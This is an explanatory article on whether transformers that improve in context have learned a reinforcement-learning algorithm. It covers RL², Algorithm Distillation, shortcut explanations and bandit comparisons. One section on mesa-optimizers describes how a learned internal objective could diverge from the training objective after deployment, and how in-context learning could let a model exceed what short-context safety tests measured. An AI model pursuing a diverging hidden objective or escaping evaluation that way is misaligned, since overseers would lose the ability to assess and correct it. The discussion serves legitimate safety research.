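# How to interpret claims that a transformer has learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm

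## What it means to say a transformer has learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Normally a training procedure improves the agent by changing the weights, the adjustable numbers of a neural network, to make rewarded actions more likely. Some transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also improve while their weights stay fixed. Researchers freeze the network, set it a new task, and feed it a running record of its own states, actions and rewards, and its later attempts are better than its early ones. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and the record is the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for agents that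 solve new tasks by conditioning on such a record, without parameter updates.

People disagree about what causes the improvement, though few doubt that it occurs. On a strong reading, pretraining (the earlier training, over many tasks, that set the weights) has built a second reinforcement-learning algorithm into the network, which runs whenever the network processes its input. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), something like this seems to be the "only plausible explanation". *TR-ICRL* (2026) presents the same idea as a hypothesis. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which studies language models that receive past attempts and their rewards as plain text, argues instead that the process is closer to ordinary learning from examples in the prompt than to reinforcement learning.

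### States, rewards and values

Textbooks describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a maze, the state might be the agent's square, the actions might be moves in four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the exit. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

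The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

A new agent has to estimate these values, and temporal-difference (TD) learning does so one step at a time. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes the TD error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and adds αδ to V(s), where α is a small number called the learning rate. Say V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 4, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 3.6 − 2 = 2.6, and a learning rate of 0.1 lifts V(s) to 2.26. Note that V(s′) is itself only a guess. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping, and it is a fairly distinctive step: an agent that simply averages the total reward it collected after each visit to s never takes it.

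Q-learning applies the idea to actions. Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

with the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Most practical versions sometimes try something else, because an agent that never explores may never find the better option. Q-learning is "model-free": it stores how good actions are and nothing about where they lead. A "model-based" method learns where actions lead and plans ahead with that knowledge.

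The simplest interesting task is the bandit, named after the slot machine. It has one state and several arms, each paying out with its own unknown probability. Because there is no next state, the Q-learning update simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a)).

### Attention with fixed weights

A transformer takes in a sequence of items and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Here the sequence is the history: state, action, reward, state, action, reward, and so on. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Position i computes a query vector qᵢ, every position j offers a key vector kⱼ and a content vector vⱼ, and position i receives a weighted average of the contents:

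outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with weights wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. (The literature calls vⱼ the "value" vector, which has nothing to do with the value of a state.) In most models that produce one action after another, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the position at which the network must choose an action can, for instance, collect the rewards that followed each action earlier in the record.

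A forward pass is one computation from input to output. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* writes the policy as π_θ(· | q, C_t), where θ is the weights, q is a description of the task and C_t is the record of everything before attempt t. Between forward passes, θ stays fixed, C_t grows, and the probabilities of the actions shift. The formula doesn't specify how they shift. A transformer has no separate table of Q-values that it overwrites from step to step. If it does anything like Q-learning, it has to rebuild the estimates from the record, or from activations (the intermediate vectors) at earlier positions, using a fixed number of layers.

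### The recurrent agents of 2016

In November 2016, before anyone made the claim about transformers, two groups claimed that recurrent networks had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Recurrent networks read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward as memory.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on MDPs drawn at random from a family of related ones. The agent played several episodes in each MDP, and its hidden state carried over between episodes, resetting only when a new MDP began. An ordinary, slow reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward across all the episodes in an MDP. Under that objective, exploration that lowers reward in the first episode can be worthwhile if it raises reward in the second. Duan and colleagues call the result a "fast" reinforcement-learning algorithm whose state is stored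 in the network's activations.

On bandits with 5 arms and 10 pulls, the agent collected an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player, and it matched the Gittins score, so the shortfall came from the slow outer algorithm and not from what the network could represent. In small mazes, the agent's average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, then rose to about 43 in later episodes, which went beyond the two episodes per maze covered in training.

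In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reported similar experiments at DeepMind and concluded more boldly that the network's dynamics "implement a second, quite separate RL procedure". With frozen weights, their agent beat two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, on two-armed bandits, but it did not beat the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance dropped to chance. In one task, an eleventh arm gave a low reward but revealed which of the other ten gave the highest, and the trained agent pulled it once and then went straight to the best arm. In another, reward probabilities drifted slowly in some episodes and fast in others, and the agent's choices fitted a higher learning rate in the fast ones. This flexibility is evidence that rewards in the input drive the adaptation, and later writers kept Wang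 and colleagues' description. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) likewise describes the trained network as running a fast procedure, much like reinforcement learning, in its changing activity.

Researchers have differed over whether this was a discovery. In August 2020 Adam Scholl posted *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post summarised an interview with Botvinick, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, who said of later work by his group that a second learning algorithm emerges as if "out of thin air". This seemed to require only a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that cannot see which arm is best has to use past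 rewards to find out, so any good policy for the task depends on history, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. Shah later accepted both descriptions, "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm", as reasonable. He objected to readers who treated a predictable result as important news. He was right about the behaviour. His argument also implies that if theory predicts the agent will explore and then exploit regardless of its internal mechanism, observing that behaviour reveals almost nothing about the mechanism. Other commenters were already proposing incompatible mechanisms. One suggested a simple heuristic along the lines of "mostly pick whatever paid best recently", and another replied that the networks approximate Bayesian inference.

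### Five explanations of the same improvement

Duan and colleagues trained a maze agent whose second episode was about a quarter shorter than its first. This kind of result has at least five possible explanations.

The least interesting case is a fixed policy that only gains information about the current state. For example, a robot with a poor camera may be unable to tell from its first few frames which corridor it is in, even in a building it was trained in. Its movements improve once later frames show where it is, but it has learned nothing about what brings reward.

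Task recognition means using the context to identify one of the tasks that training stored in the weights. A network that had memorised a thousand mazes could use the first episode to work out which maze it was in, then replay the stored route. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 maze configurations but tested on 1,000 separately generated ones and on larger mazes. The second episode was shorter than the first in both tests (152 steps against 180 in the larger mazes), so literal replay is unlikely to be the full explanation there. It remains a possible explanation in many other experiments.

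A shortcut is a simple rule that works only because of some regularity in the task family, the set of related tasks from which the experimenters draw training and test tasks. In these mazes the target stays in the same place for the whole series of episodes, so the rule "go back to where the reward was" is enough to find it, without value estimates or any general notion of learning from reward. The rule would fail if the target moved halfway through the series.

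Bayesian inference over the task family is more demanding. The network starts from a prior p(m), the frequency of each task m in training, and combines it with the context C:

p(m | C) ∝ p(m) · p(C | m).

A Bayes-optimal learner acts to maximise expected reward under its posterior over tasks, including the reward that better information will bring later. *Meta-learned models of cognition* builds on recent results that training across many tasks can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. A network that came close to the optimum on its training family of tasks would have to behave much like such a learner. This doesn't guarantee how it will behave outside that family, since the prior gives no weight to tasks that could not occur in training.

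People who say a transformer "learned reinforcement learning" usually mean that it learned a procedure that turns rewards into better choices, even on tasks outside the family it was trained on. Q-learning is such a procedure. It can be slow and inefficient, but the same update applies to mazes, bandits and board games. The agents of 2016 showed only a little of this breadth. Wang and colleagues found that training on bandits whose two arms were linked (one paid with probability p, the other with 1 − p) hurt performance on bandits with independent arms. They did not see this as a problem, because in their account the learned procedure is supposed to exploit the structure of its training tasks, and a policy trained on linked arms may come to rely on the link.

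These accounts overlap. If the task family contains only a handful of tasks, Bayesian inference over the family is task recognition with well-calibrated uncertainty. If the target never moves, the Bayesian agent may also just return to it. Thompson sampling draws one guess from the posterior and acts on it, so it is both a Bayesian method and a textbook reinforcement-learning algorithm. Duan and colleagues point out that an unknown MDP is formally a partially observable one, in which the identity of the task is a hidden part of the state. On that view, every agent in this literature, including a Q-learner, is a fixed policy gaining information about the current state. That label is useful only if it is reserved for cases where the rules and rewards are already familiar and only the agent's situation is uncertain.

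It is more useful, then, to ask how much of the network's behavior comes from pretraining, how much comes from the context, and what happens when the two conflict. It would be a mistake to expect the answers to confirm explanation four and rule out explanation three.

### Behaviour, internal steps and new kinds of task

"The transformer has learned Q-learning" can express three separate claims, and papers often slide from one to another.

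A claim about behaviour concerns only inputs and outputs, for example that the network makes the same choices as Q-learning when given the same history. Even this is hard to establish from total reward, because quite different methods can earn nearly the same amount. In the 5-arm, 10-pull bandit from *RL²*, the trained network scored 6.7, as did UCB, while three other human-designed methods scored 6.6 (the Gittins index, a greedy player, and a mostly greedy player that sometimes explores). Comparing individual choices distinguishes methods better. When Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule, Rescorla–Wagner (the same update as the one-state Q-learning rule above), to their agent's choices in the drifting bandit, the fit improved once they allowed for choices that the rule could not explain. They concluded that the agent's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

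A claim about internal steps means that the network computes what the algorithm computes. For TD learning, the activations must contain value estimates, the network must form something like r + γV(s′) − V(s) from them, and the result must change later estimates. Behaviour cannot establish this, as Wang and colleagues' results on the "two-step task" show. In this task, a first choice usually leads to one of two rooms and occasionally to the other, and one room gives rewards much more often. Suppose an unusual transition ends in a reward. A simple model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, while a planner switches to the choice that *usually* leads to the rewarded room. Their agent switched, which neuroscientists conventionally take as a sign of model-based planning. They noted that other interpretations exist. Because the transition probabilities never changed between episodes, the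 weights could simply hold the rule "reward in this room, so take that action", which would produce the same choices without planning.

The third claim is that the match holds on new kinds of task. A task held out from training is not necessarily a new kind of task. It may differ from the training tasks only in the position of a goal or the payout of a bandit arm.

None of the three claims implies the others. A large enough lookup table would reproduce Q-learning's choices on a small family of tasks without computing any Q-values. A network might carry out TD updates in its layers, but only for the number of states and range of rewards used in training. A network might also adapt to many kinds of unfamiliar tasks by a method no textbook describes, which would support a claim about reach but refute the claim that it runs Q-learning.

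### An example with two arms

Agreement on the training tasks can establish little, as a toy case shows. In a two-armed bandit, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and which arm is which is set at random for each new task.

Suppose a greedy Q-learning agent starts with both Q-values at 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.1, and chooses its first arm at random. If it wins, that arm's Q-value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, and the agent stays with the arm permanently. If it loses, the Q-value falls to 0.45, and the agent switches to the other arm, wins, and stays there. A second agent stores no numbers and only follows the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". Given the same first pull, it makes exactly the same choices as the first agent in every task of the family, however long the task runs, so a transformer that fits one agent perfectly also fits the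 other perfectly.

In a slightly different environment, where an arm gives a reward nine times in a row and then misses once, the two rules choose differently. After nine wins the arm's Q-value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.81. The miss multiplies that by 0.9, which leaves about 0.73. The untried arm is still at 0.5, so Q-learning stays with the first arm, while the other rule switches because the last pull was a loss.

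The two therefore behave differently on a history that the training tasks could never produce. But a transformer that stays with the left arm after a miss isn't necessarily a Q-learner. A network that recognises tasks might also stay, because it identifies the task from the first pull as the one where the left arm pays and ignores later results. A longer run of misses would distinguish Q-learning from task recognition. At the fifth miss in a row, the Q-value drops to about 0.48 and Q-learning switches arms, while the task-recognising network stays with the left one. For a strict Bayesian, Bayes' rule gives no answer after even one miss, because the prior assumes that an arm that has paid once always pays, and so assigns the miss zero probability.

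Even if researchers knew that the network was doing Q-learning, they could not infer its learning rate from its choices on the training tasks, since any rate between 0 and 1 produces the same choices there. Agreement on the training tasks does not identify the algorithm. To identify it, researchers have to test the network on inputs for which the candidate algorithms produce different choices, or examine its internal computations.

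### Mesa-optimizers and why the answer matters

AI safety researchers became interested in these claims because of an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is an optimisation process that searches through possible weights for ones that score well, and it could produce a network that runs an optimisation process of its own. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. Trained networks are usually not optimisers. An image classifier, for example, has low error because training selected for low error, but it does not search for anything when it labels a photograph.

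Safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. Developers choose the training objective, but they do not directly choose the objective of whatever process training builds inside the network, and the two could agree throughout training and diverge later. The paper uses the term "inner alignment" for the task of making them match. A transformer that runs a real reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass would be a natural candidate for a mesa-optimizer, since it would be improving a policy by some standard of success, and it would be important to know which standard. A more mundane concern arises when a developer considers a model safe because it cannot do certain things. If the model can pick up new skills from its context after release, tests on short contexts may miss what it can do on long ones.

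Both concerns apply less strongly to the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss", which compares no alternatives and pursues no objective in any interesting sense. Yet on the two-arm tasks it looks just like a learner that does both. Improvement in context is therefore weak evidence of a mesa-optimizer. For the same reason, one commenter in the 2020 thread could accept everything said about the recurrent agents' behaviour and still deny that they were mesa-optimizers.

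Stronger evidence would have to come from tasks that simple rules can't solve. Sam Marks proposed such a test in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a late-2022 post about Algorithm Distillation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this method in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* to train a transformer to predict other agents' actions from their training histories. If an agent trained only to reach a fixed spot could then learn, from context alone, to collect keys and unlock boxes, Marks would take that as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a reasonably general reinforcement-learning algorithm. He would not be impressed if it only learned to reach a different fixed spot.

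## Algorithm Distillation: imitating the training histories of other agents

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind published in October 2022, trains a transformer to predict the next action in recordings of other agents. Each recording covers an agent's training, from its early, poor episodes to its late, competent ones. The recurrent agents of 2016 learned to adapt because an outer algorithm rewarded them for it, whereas this transformer learns only from prediction, without such a reward. When the researchers place the trained transformer in a new task, it also performs poorly at first and then becomes competent.

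### From recordings to an agent

The researchers first train a separate agent on each of many tasks, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm called the source algorithm. They save every observation, action and reward, and call each agent's record a learning history. For their grid rooms, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories from A3C, a method that adjusts a policy network in small gradient steps while many copies of the agent act in parallel. For a 3D maze they collected 4,000 from DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

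They then cut stretches out of these histories, starting at random points and ideally long enough to span several episodes, and train the transformer to minimise

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here n runs over histories and t over steps, aₜ is the action the source agent took, oₜ is what it observed, and hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards in the stretch. The transformer receives rewards only as input, and the loss is low if it gives high probability to whatever the source agent did, whether or not the action was good.

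At test time, the transformer gets a new task and an empty context. As it acts, its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context, which holds only the most recent steps.

Imitation normally copies a fixed level of skill, but the argument is that this agent can improve because the source agents were improving while the researchers recorded them. To predict an action from the middle of a history, the network has to infer from the context how good the source agent was at that point, then predict what a slightly better agent would do. Laskin and colleagues call this mapping, from evidence of one policy to a better policy, a "policy improvement operator". At test time, the better actions enter the context, and the network can then improve on those.

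This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. In one set of runs, the source agent trained for 2,000 episodes per task. Four consecutive episodes are 0.2% of such a history, and a learner that takes small gradient steps barely changes in that time. A network that continued at the current level of skill would therefore have only slightly higher loss than one that predicted the improvement. If the trained agent improves quickly, something other than faithful copying of the source's updates is probably involved.

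Laskin and colleagues define "algorithm" very broadly, as any policy conditioned on a history long enough to span learning updates, for instance across episodes. Q-learning fits this definition, and so does the rule "go back to wherever you last found a reward". The claim that a transformer has distilled an algorithm in this sense is therefore only about its behaviour.

### Searching for invisible goals

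Besides a bandit experiment, the paper has four navigation environments in which the agent cannot see the goal and can learn where it is only from a reward.

| Environment | Layout and start | Reward | Possible tasks | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 9 × 9 grid, start in the centre | 1 for every step on the goal | 81 | 20 |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 17 × 17 grid, start in the centre | 1, once, on reaching the goal | 289 | 20 |
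| Dark Key-to-Door | 9 × 9 grid, random start | 1 for an invisible key, then 1 for an invisible door | 81² = 6,561 | 50 |
| Watermaze | 3D room seen through 72 × 96 pixel images, start in the centre | 1 for reaching a hidden platform | infinitely many | 50 |

The transformer improved within its context in all four environments. Laskin and colleagues compared it with an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, whose performance they treated as an approximate upper bound. The transformer matched that agent's final performance in the grid rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. They took the Dark Room result as evidence of credit assignment, because the transformer learned to maximise total reward although it saw only the reward for each step. They took the result on the hard version as evidence of exploration. They took the Key-to-Door result as evidence of generalisation, since fewer than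 2,000 of its 6,561 tasks had appeared in training.

The main control was expert distillation, which used the same network, loss and multi-episode contexts as Algorithm Distillation, but trained only on recordings of agents that had already mastered their task. In Dark Room, its hard version and Watermaze, the expert-distilled agent's performance stayed flat or got worse. In Key-to-Door it improved slightly, which the paper attributes to random starts that occasionally placed the agent next to the key.

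Another experiment varied the length of the context. The first signs of improvement appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and the agent needed two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. (The text places this experiment in Dark Room, the figure's caption in Key-to-Door.)

The transformer also learned a new task in far fewer steps than its source algorithm, partly because of how the training data was recorded. The A3C runs used 100 parallel actors, and the researchers saved each actor's history separately, so a single history appears to show fast learning even though the whole system used 100 times as much experience. To remove this effect, Laskin and colleagues trained A3C with a single actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. A transformer trained on the resulting 200-episode histories again learned test tasks much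 faster than the source did. In the main experiments, the source agents eventually performed slightly better than the transformer.

"Data-efficient" here refers only to experience in the new task. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, 2024) put the source data behind the Key-to-Door result at about 204.8 million steps. An A3C agent that starts from scratch uses no source data.

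### Marks's shortcut and what it earns

Marks wrote his critique for readers who had heard that a transformer could learn an unfamiliar game by running a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally. He pointed out how little the tasks differ. Dark Room's 81 tasks share the same room, moves and starting square, and differ only in which square is the goal. Because the goal stays in the same place across episodes, a single rewarded step identifies the task, and the agent can play perfectly from then on.

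Marks proposed that the agent had learned roughly this rule: if the context contains an episode that ended in a reward, walk to where that episode ended, and otherwise move more or less at random. He allowed that the agent might also act more clumsily when the context seems to come from a clumsy agent, and might try a different part of the room after an episode without reward. The same rule would also have worked in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, where the target also stayed put. Marks worked through Dark Room in detail and thought his criticism applied equally to the other experiments.

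Once the agent knows the goal in Dark Room, it can follow the rule to earn an average of about 16.5 rewards in 20 steps if the step that lands on the goal is rewarded, or about 15.6 if rewards begin one step later. With the starting square at (0, 0) and the goal at (x, y), where both coordinates are between −4 and 4, the walk takes d = |x| + |y| steps. The average of |x| over the nine columns is 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 9 ≈ 2.22, and the same holds for |y|, so the average walk is about 4.44 steps. The agent collects 21 − d rewards in the first case (or 20 if the goal is the starting square) and 20 − d in the second.

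So the rule earns roughly 16 out of 20. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) supports this estimate. It describes a Dark Room policy that scored 6.36 as 40% of optimal, which implies an optimum of about 15.9.

No agent in Dark Room can do better than walking straight to the goal and staying there, so we can't tell Marks's rule from full Q-learning by the final score.

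The search before the first reward is more informative. Apart from the starting square there are 80 squares, and an episode has 20 steps, so even a methodical searcher needs at least four episodes to check them all. A random walker keeps revisiting squares and needs many more. On the 17 by 17 grid the minimum is 15 episodes. Comparing how quickly the agents, a random walker and a methodical searcher find their first reward would help show whether the agents had learned to explore. The published curves average over many goals and runs, so they don't show this directly. In the hard version, Laskin and colleagues found that label smoothing, a training technique that gives some probability to actions the source did not take, helped up to a point. This hints that the agent finds goals partly by wandering, since label smoothing would plausibly help such an agent.

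Researchers still use Dark Room despite the objection. For example, *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) treats a 10 by 10 version as a standard benchmark, with 80 goals for training and 20 held out. Other work has adopted a position close to Marks's. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes environments such as Dark Room as too simple to demonstrate generalisation to unseen tasks, and adds tests on types of task absent from training.

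### Why experts make poor teachers

If the agent only has to return to the goal, expert recordings might seem enough to teach it that. The failure of expert distillation therefore looks at first like evidence that the transformer can learn only if its training data includes examples of learning.

Laskin and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of exploration. An expert never searches, so the training data has no examples of the searching that the agent must do at test time. Marks accepted this and added a reason why the agent doesn't adjust when it fails. Every episode in the expert recordings ends in success, so the reward carries no information, and the network has no examples from which to learn to act differently when it gets no reward.

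Within any stretch of expert data, the agent walks to the same square in every episode, so the rule "go where the last episode ended" predicts its actions well without using reward. At test time the context starts empty, and the network heads for some square that was a goal in training. There is no reward there, but the context now shows an agent walking to that square, so the network goes there again. It would stay stuck unless the real goal lay on the way.

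In a separate experiment in Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with part of a source agent's history, taken from anywhere between nearly random and nearly expert behaviour. The expert-distilled agent improved slightly and then stayed at roughly the level of that history, as one would expect from a network that repeats the behaviour in its context. The agent trained on full learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal.

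On this account the training data must contain failures as well as successes, but it need not contain any learning. Zisman and colleagues came close to testing this in 2023 with a simple program that was given the goal's location and walked to it. They corrupted its actions with noise. Every action was random at the start of each history, and the share of random actions then fell step by step to zero, where it stayed for the last tenth of the data. The result looks like a learning history, but the program improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of the rewards it received.

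A transformer trained on these fake histories still improved in context. In Dark Room it trained on 65 goals and found its way to the other 16, and it also generalised in Key-to-Door. Zisman and colleagues concluded that distilling a learning algorithm is unnecessary. One can go further, because the recordings contain no update rule that the network could have copied. The best way to predict the next action in this data is to find the goal from the rewards in the context, estimate how noisy the program currently is, and act accordingly, which is Marks's rule together with his refinement about clumsiness.

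A transformer trained on genuine histories may still learn something different. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried the noise method in SafeDarkRoom, a variant with safety constraints and an explicit cost signal, and the agent failed to generalise outside its training distribution. The paper attributes the failure to artificial trajectories that do not reflect real learning dynamics. Real histories may therefore contain something that artificial ones lack when the task involves more than finding a square, but the noise method's failure does not identify what that is.

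### Results that fit the shortcut, and results that strain it

The context-length result is consistent with an agent that returns to a goal it has already reached. Such an agent needs an earlier success in its context, and if the context is shorter than an episode, the success has usually dropped out by the time the agent could use it. A policy improvement operator would need a context of similar length, so the result is also consistent with Laskin and colleagues' claim.

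We would also expect the shortcut to be fast. A3C needs many small gradient steps to turn a first success into reliable behavior, whereas the rule needs only one success. But one commenter asked Marks why, if the transformer imitates whole training runs, it is so bad at imitating the slow early part.

The short context may explain most of why the network learns faster than the source agent. Suppose that the training stretches contain agents at every level of skill equally often, where skill is the chance of reaching the goal in an episode. If the context contains four episodes, one of them successful, the best estimate of the chance that the recorded agent succeeds next time is (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or one in three. The source agent might have had only a one in twenty chance at its first success. Because the stretches start at random points, the context doesn't show whether the agent is a lucky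 beginner or half-trained, and the network acts like the half-trained one. Its next successes then raise the estimate further. In this toy case, good prediction alone makes the network learn faster than the source.

In the toy case, the agent doesn't reach the best performance, because four successes out of four only give an estimate of five in six. In practice, many stretches come from late in training, when the source is already good, which raises the estimate. The commenter also suggested that copying a good previous run may be such an easy heuristic that it dominates, and that skilled behaviour may be more predictable than clumsy behaviour, so that any bias towards likely actions favours skill.

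The second of these might also explain a result from the noise experiments. When Zisman and colleagues never let the noise fall to zero, the best policy in the Dark Room data scored 6.36, but the transformer scored 14.08. Because random errors are spread across all directions while correct moves head towards the goal, an agent that favours the most likely action would remove much of the noise.

The experiment with partial demonstrations is harder for Marks's rule to explain. Without his refinement, the rule predicts that the agent should play almost perfectly as soon as the context shows one reward. Laskin and colleagues instead report that the agent improved towards the optimum, and did so faster when the supplied policy was better. The refined rule can explain this, because an agent that matches the apparent skill in its context will improve gradually. But it also begins to resemble Laskin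 and colleagues' own claim that the agent infers a level of skill and then exceeds it. The reported curves are also averages, which would rise smoothly even if each run jumped at a different moment, so single runs would be needed to tell a jump from gradual improvement.

Later work also supports the refinement. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, distilled models inherit the suboptimal behaviour of the algorithms they imitate, mainly because those algorithms update gradually. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) repeated the method in Key-to-Door, where it scored below two methods that train with extra information (optimal actions for one, desired returns for the other). The paper attributes the lower score to a source algorithm that was itself far from optimal. The quality of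 the source would have much less effect on an agent that simply returned to known rewards, at least once it had found them.

Key-to-Door is the hardest task to solve with the shortcut. The agent has to find two places in order and remember whether it already holds the key, because the current observation doesn't include that information. It starts each episode on a random square, so it cannot replay a stored route. It also handled combinations of key and door that it had never seen.

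Still, the rule easily stretches to cover this if it becomes "go to where the first reward was, then to where the second one was". The unseen tasks are also less novel than they might seem from the numbers, because they are new pairings of familiar squares. If about 2,000 training tasks are drawn at random, each of the 81 squares holds the key in roughly 25 of them and the door in roughly 25 others. The result does rule out a network that can only recognise whole tasks from training. The need for variety supports this conclusion, since agents trained on 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks showed no improvement on test tasks, and the best ones had trained on more than a thousand.

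Commenters raised Watermaze as another possible exception, since the agent there sees only small images of a much larger space. Marks replied that the platform still stays in one place across episodes, and he was right that the same rule would work. But the network would need to recognise places from the patterns on the walls and steer back to them. That takes considerable skill in navigation, but it need not involve learning from reward in any general way.

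Some commenters disagreed more about the paper's significance than about the mechanism. One thought the results might have a simple explanation and still involve some distillation of the algorithm. Another did not find the paper surprising, reasoning that generative models are fairly good at simulating agents, including agents that learn. Marks doubted that learning in context would get far. He argued that an agent that sees only its last few episodes can do well when one success reveals how to play perfectly, but that in a large, random environment it would forget observations faster than it could average them. About two years later, when a reader asked whether longer contexts had changed his mind, he still expected such learning to matter very little compared with ordinary training.

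### Looking inside the agents

Marks strongly suspected that the agents had learned roughly his rule, but he had not tested any of the trained networks. Laskin and colleagues had published attention maps showing that the transformer draws on steps from several past episodes when it chooses an action, but Marks's rule and a policy improvement operator both require that. They did not intervene on the network or look for a quantity such as a value estimate in its activations.

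In his project plan *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Víctor Levoso proposed to reproduce the agents on toy tasks, feed them synthetic histories and study their internals to find out whether they do reinforcement learning or, as Marks thought, something simpler. This looked feasible because the original transformers had only four layers. In a later proposal, *Out-of-context learning interpretability*, he wrote that he had trained such a model during 2023. By then, analyzing it was a backup plan for a different project, and the proposal contains no findings about how the model works.

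Other researchers have reproduced the behaviour. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) built its own version of Algorithm Distillation for Dark Room as a baseline, with PPO, another gradient-based method, as the source. In 2024 Zisman and colleagues used tabular Q-learning as the source and got optimal performance in Dark Room and Key-to-Door once they found the right training settings. In one case, with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories in Dark Room, they had to try more than 400 combinations of settings.

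They then built in an attention head that searches the context for earlier moments when the agent was in the same state and passes on whatever came directly afterwards. (One version also requires the same preceding action and reward.) With this lookup mechanism, just over 20 combinations were enough. In Key-to-Door, the agent generalised from 100 training tasks and 7.5 million steps of data, about a twenty-seventh of the original amount. Some variety in the training tasks was still necessary, since none of the agents generalised from only 10 Dark Room goals.

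Zisman and colleagues checked this by scrambling the matches in a 3D version of Dark Room, so that the head pointed to the wrong moments. The score fell from around 0.7 to 0.51, close to the ordinary transformer's 0.52. The gain therefore came from retrieving the right moments, not from the extra machinery. This fits Marks's view that the agent mostly has to remember where something happened, but the evidence is indirect. Q-learning also requires finding earlier visits to the same state, and showing that a built-in part helps doesn't show what an ordinary transformer learns without one.

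More recently, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a transformer to imitate each of several source algorithms, such as tabular Q-learning, whose internal state is known exactly at every step. It compared each model with its source algorithm on internal state and updates as well as actions. The distilled models had much lower error than random transformers on every measure. But random transformers are a weak baseline, and an agent using a cruder method that tracks similar quantities might also outperform them.

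## Bandits: comparing a trained transformer with known solutions

Total reward could not show which method Laskin and colleagues' room-searching agents had learned. A bandit allows a closer comparison. If each pull either wins or loses, everything relevant in a long history fits into two numbers per arm, its wins and its pulls. A researcher can use those numbers to calculate exactly what several textbook algorithms would do next and, in some settings, what the best possible agent would do. Tasks with delayed rewards are harder to analyze this way. According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, nobody had yet found an equivalent of the optimal bandit method for them. But a bandit has no next state, so it can't show whether a network bootstraps.

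### Three rules and one history

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives every arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest one. For an arm with w wins in n pulls, after t pulls of all arms together, a common version of the score is

w/n + √(2 ln t / n).

The second term is a bonus for arms with few pulls, so the agent treats an uncertain arm as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) traces this approach to 1985 and the main alternative, Thompson sampling, to 1933.

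Thompson sampling starts from a prior over each arm's chance of winning. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior after w wins in n pulls is Beta(w + 1, n − w + 1), with mean (w + 1)/(n + 2). The agent draws one value from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so its probability of pulling an arm equals the posterior probability that that arm is best.

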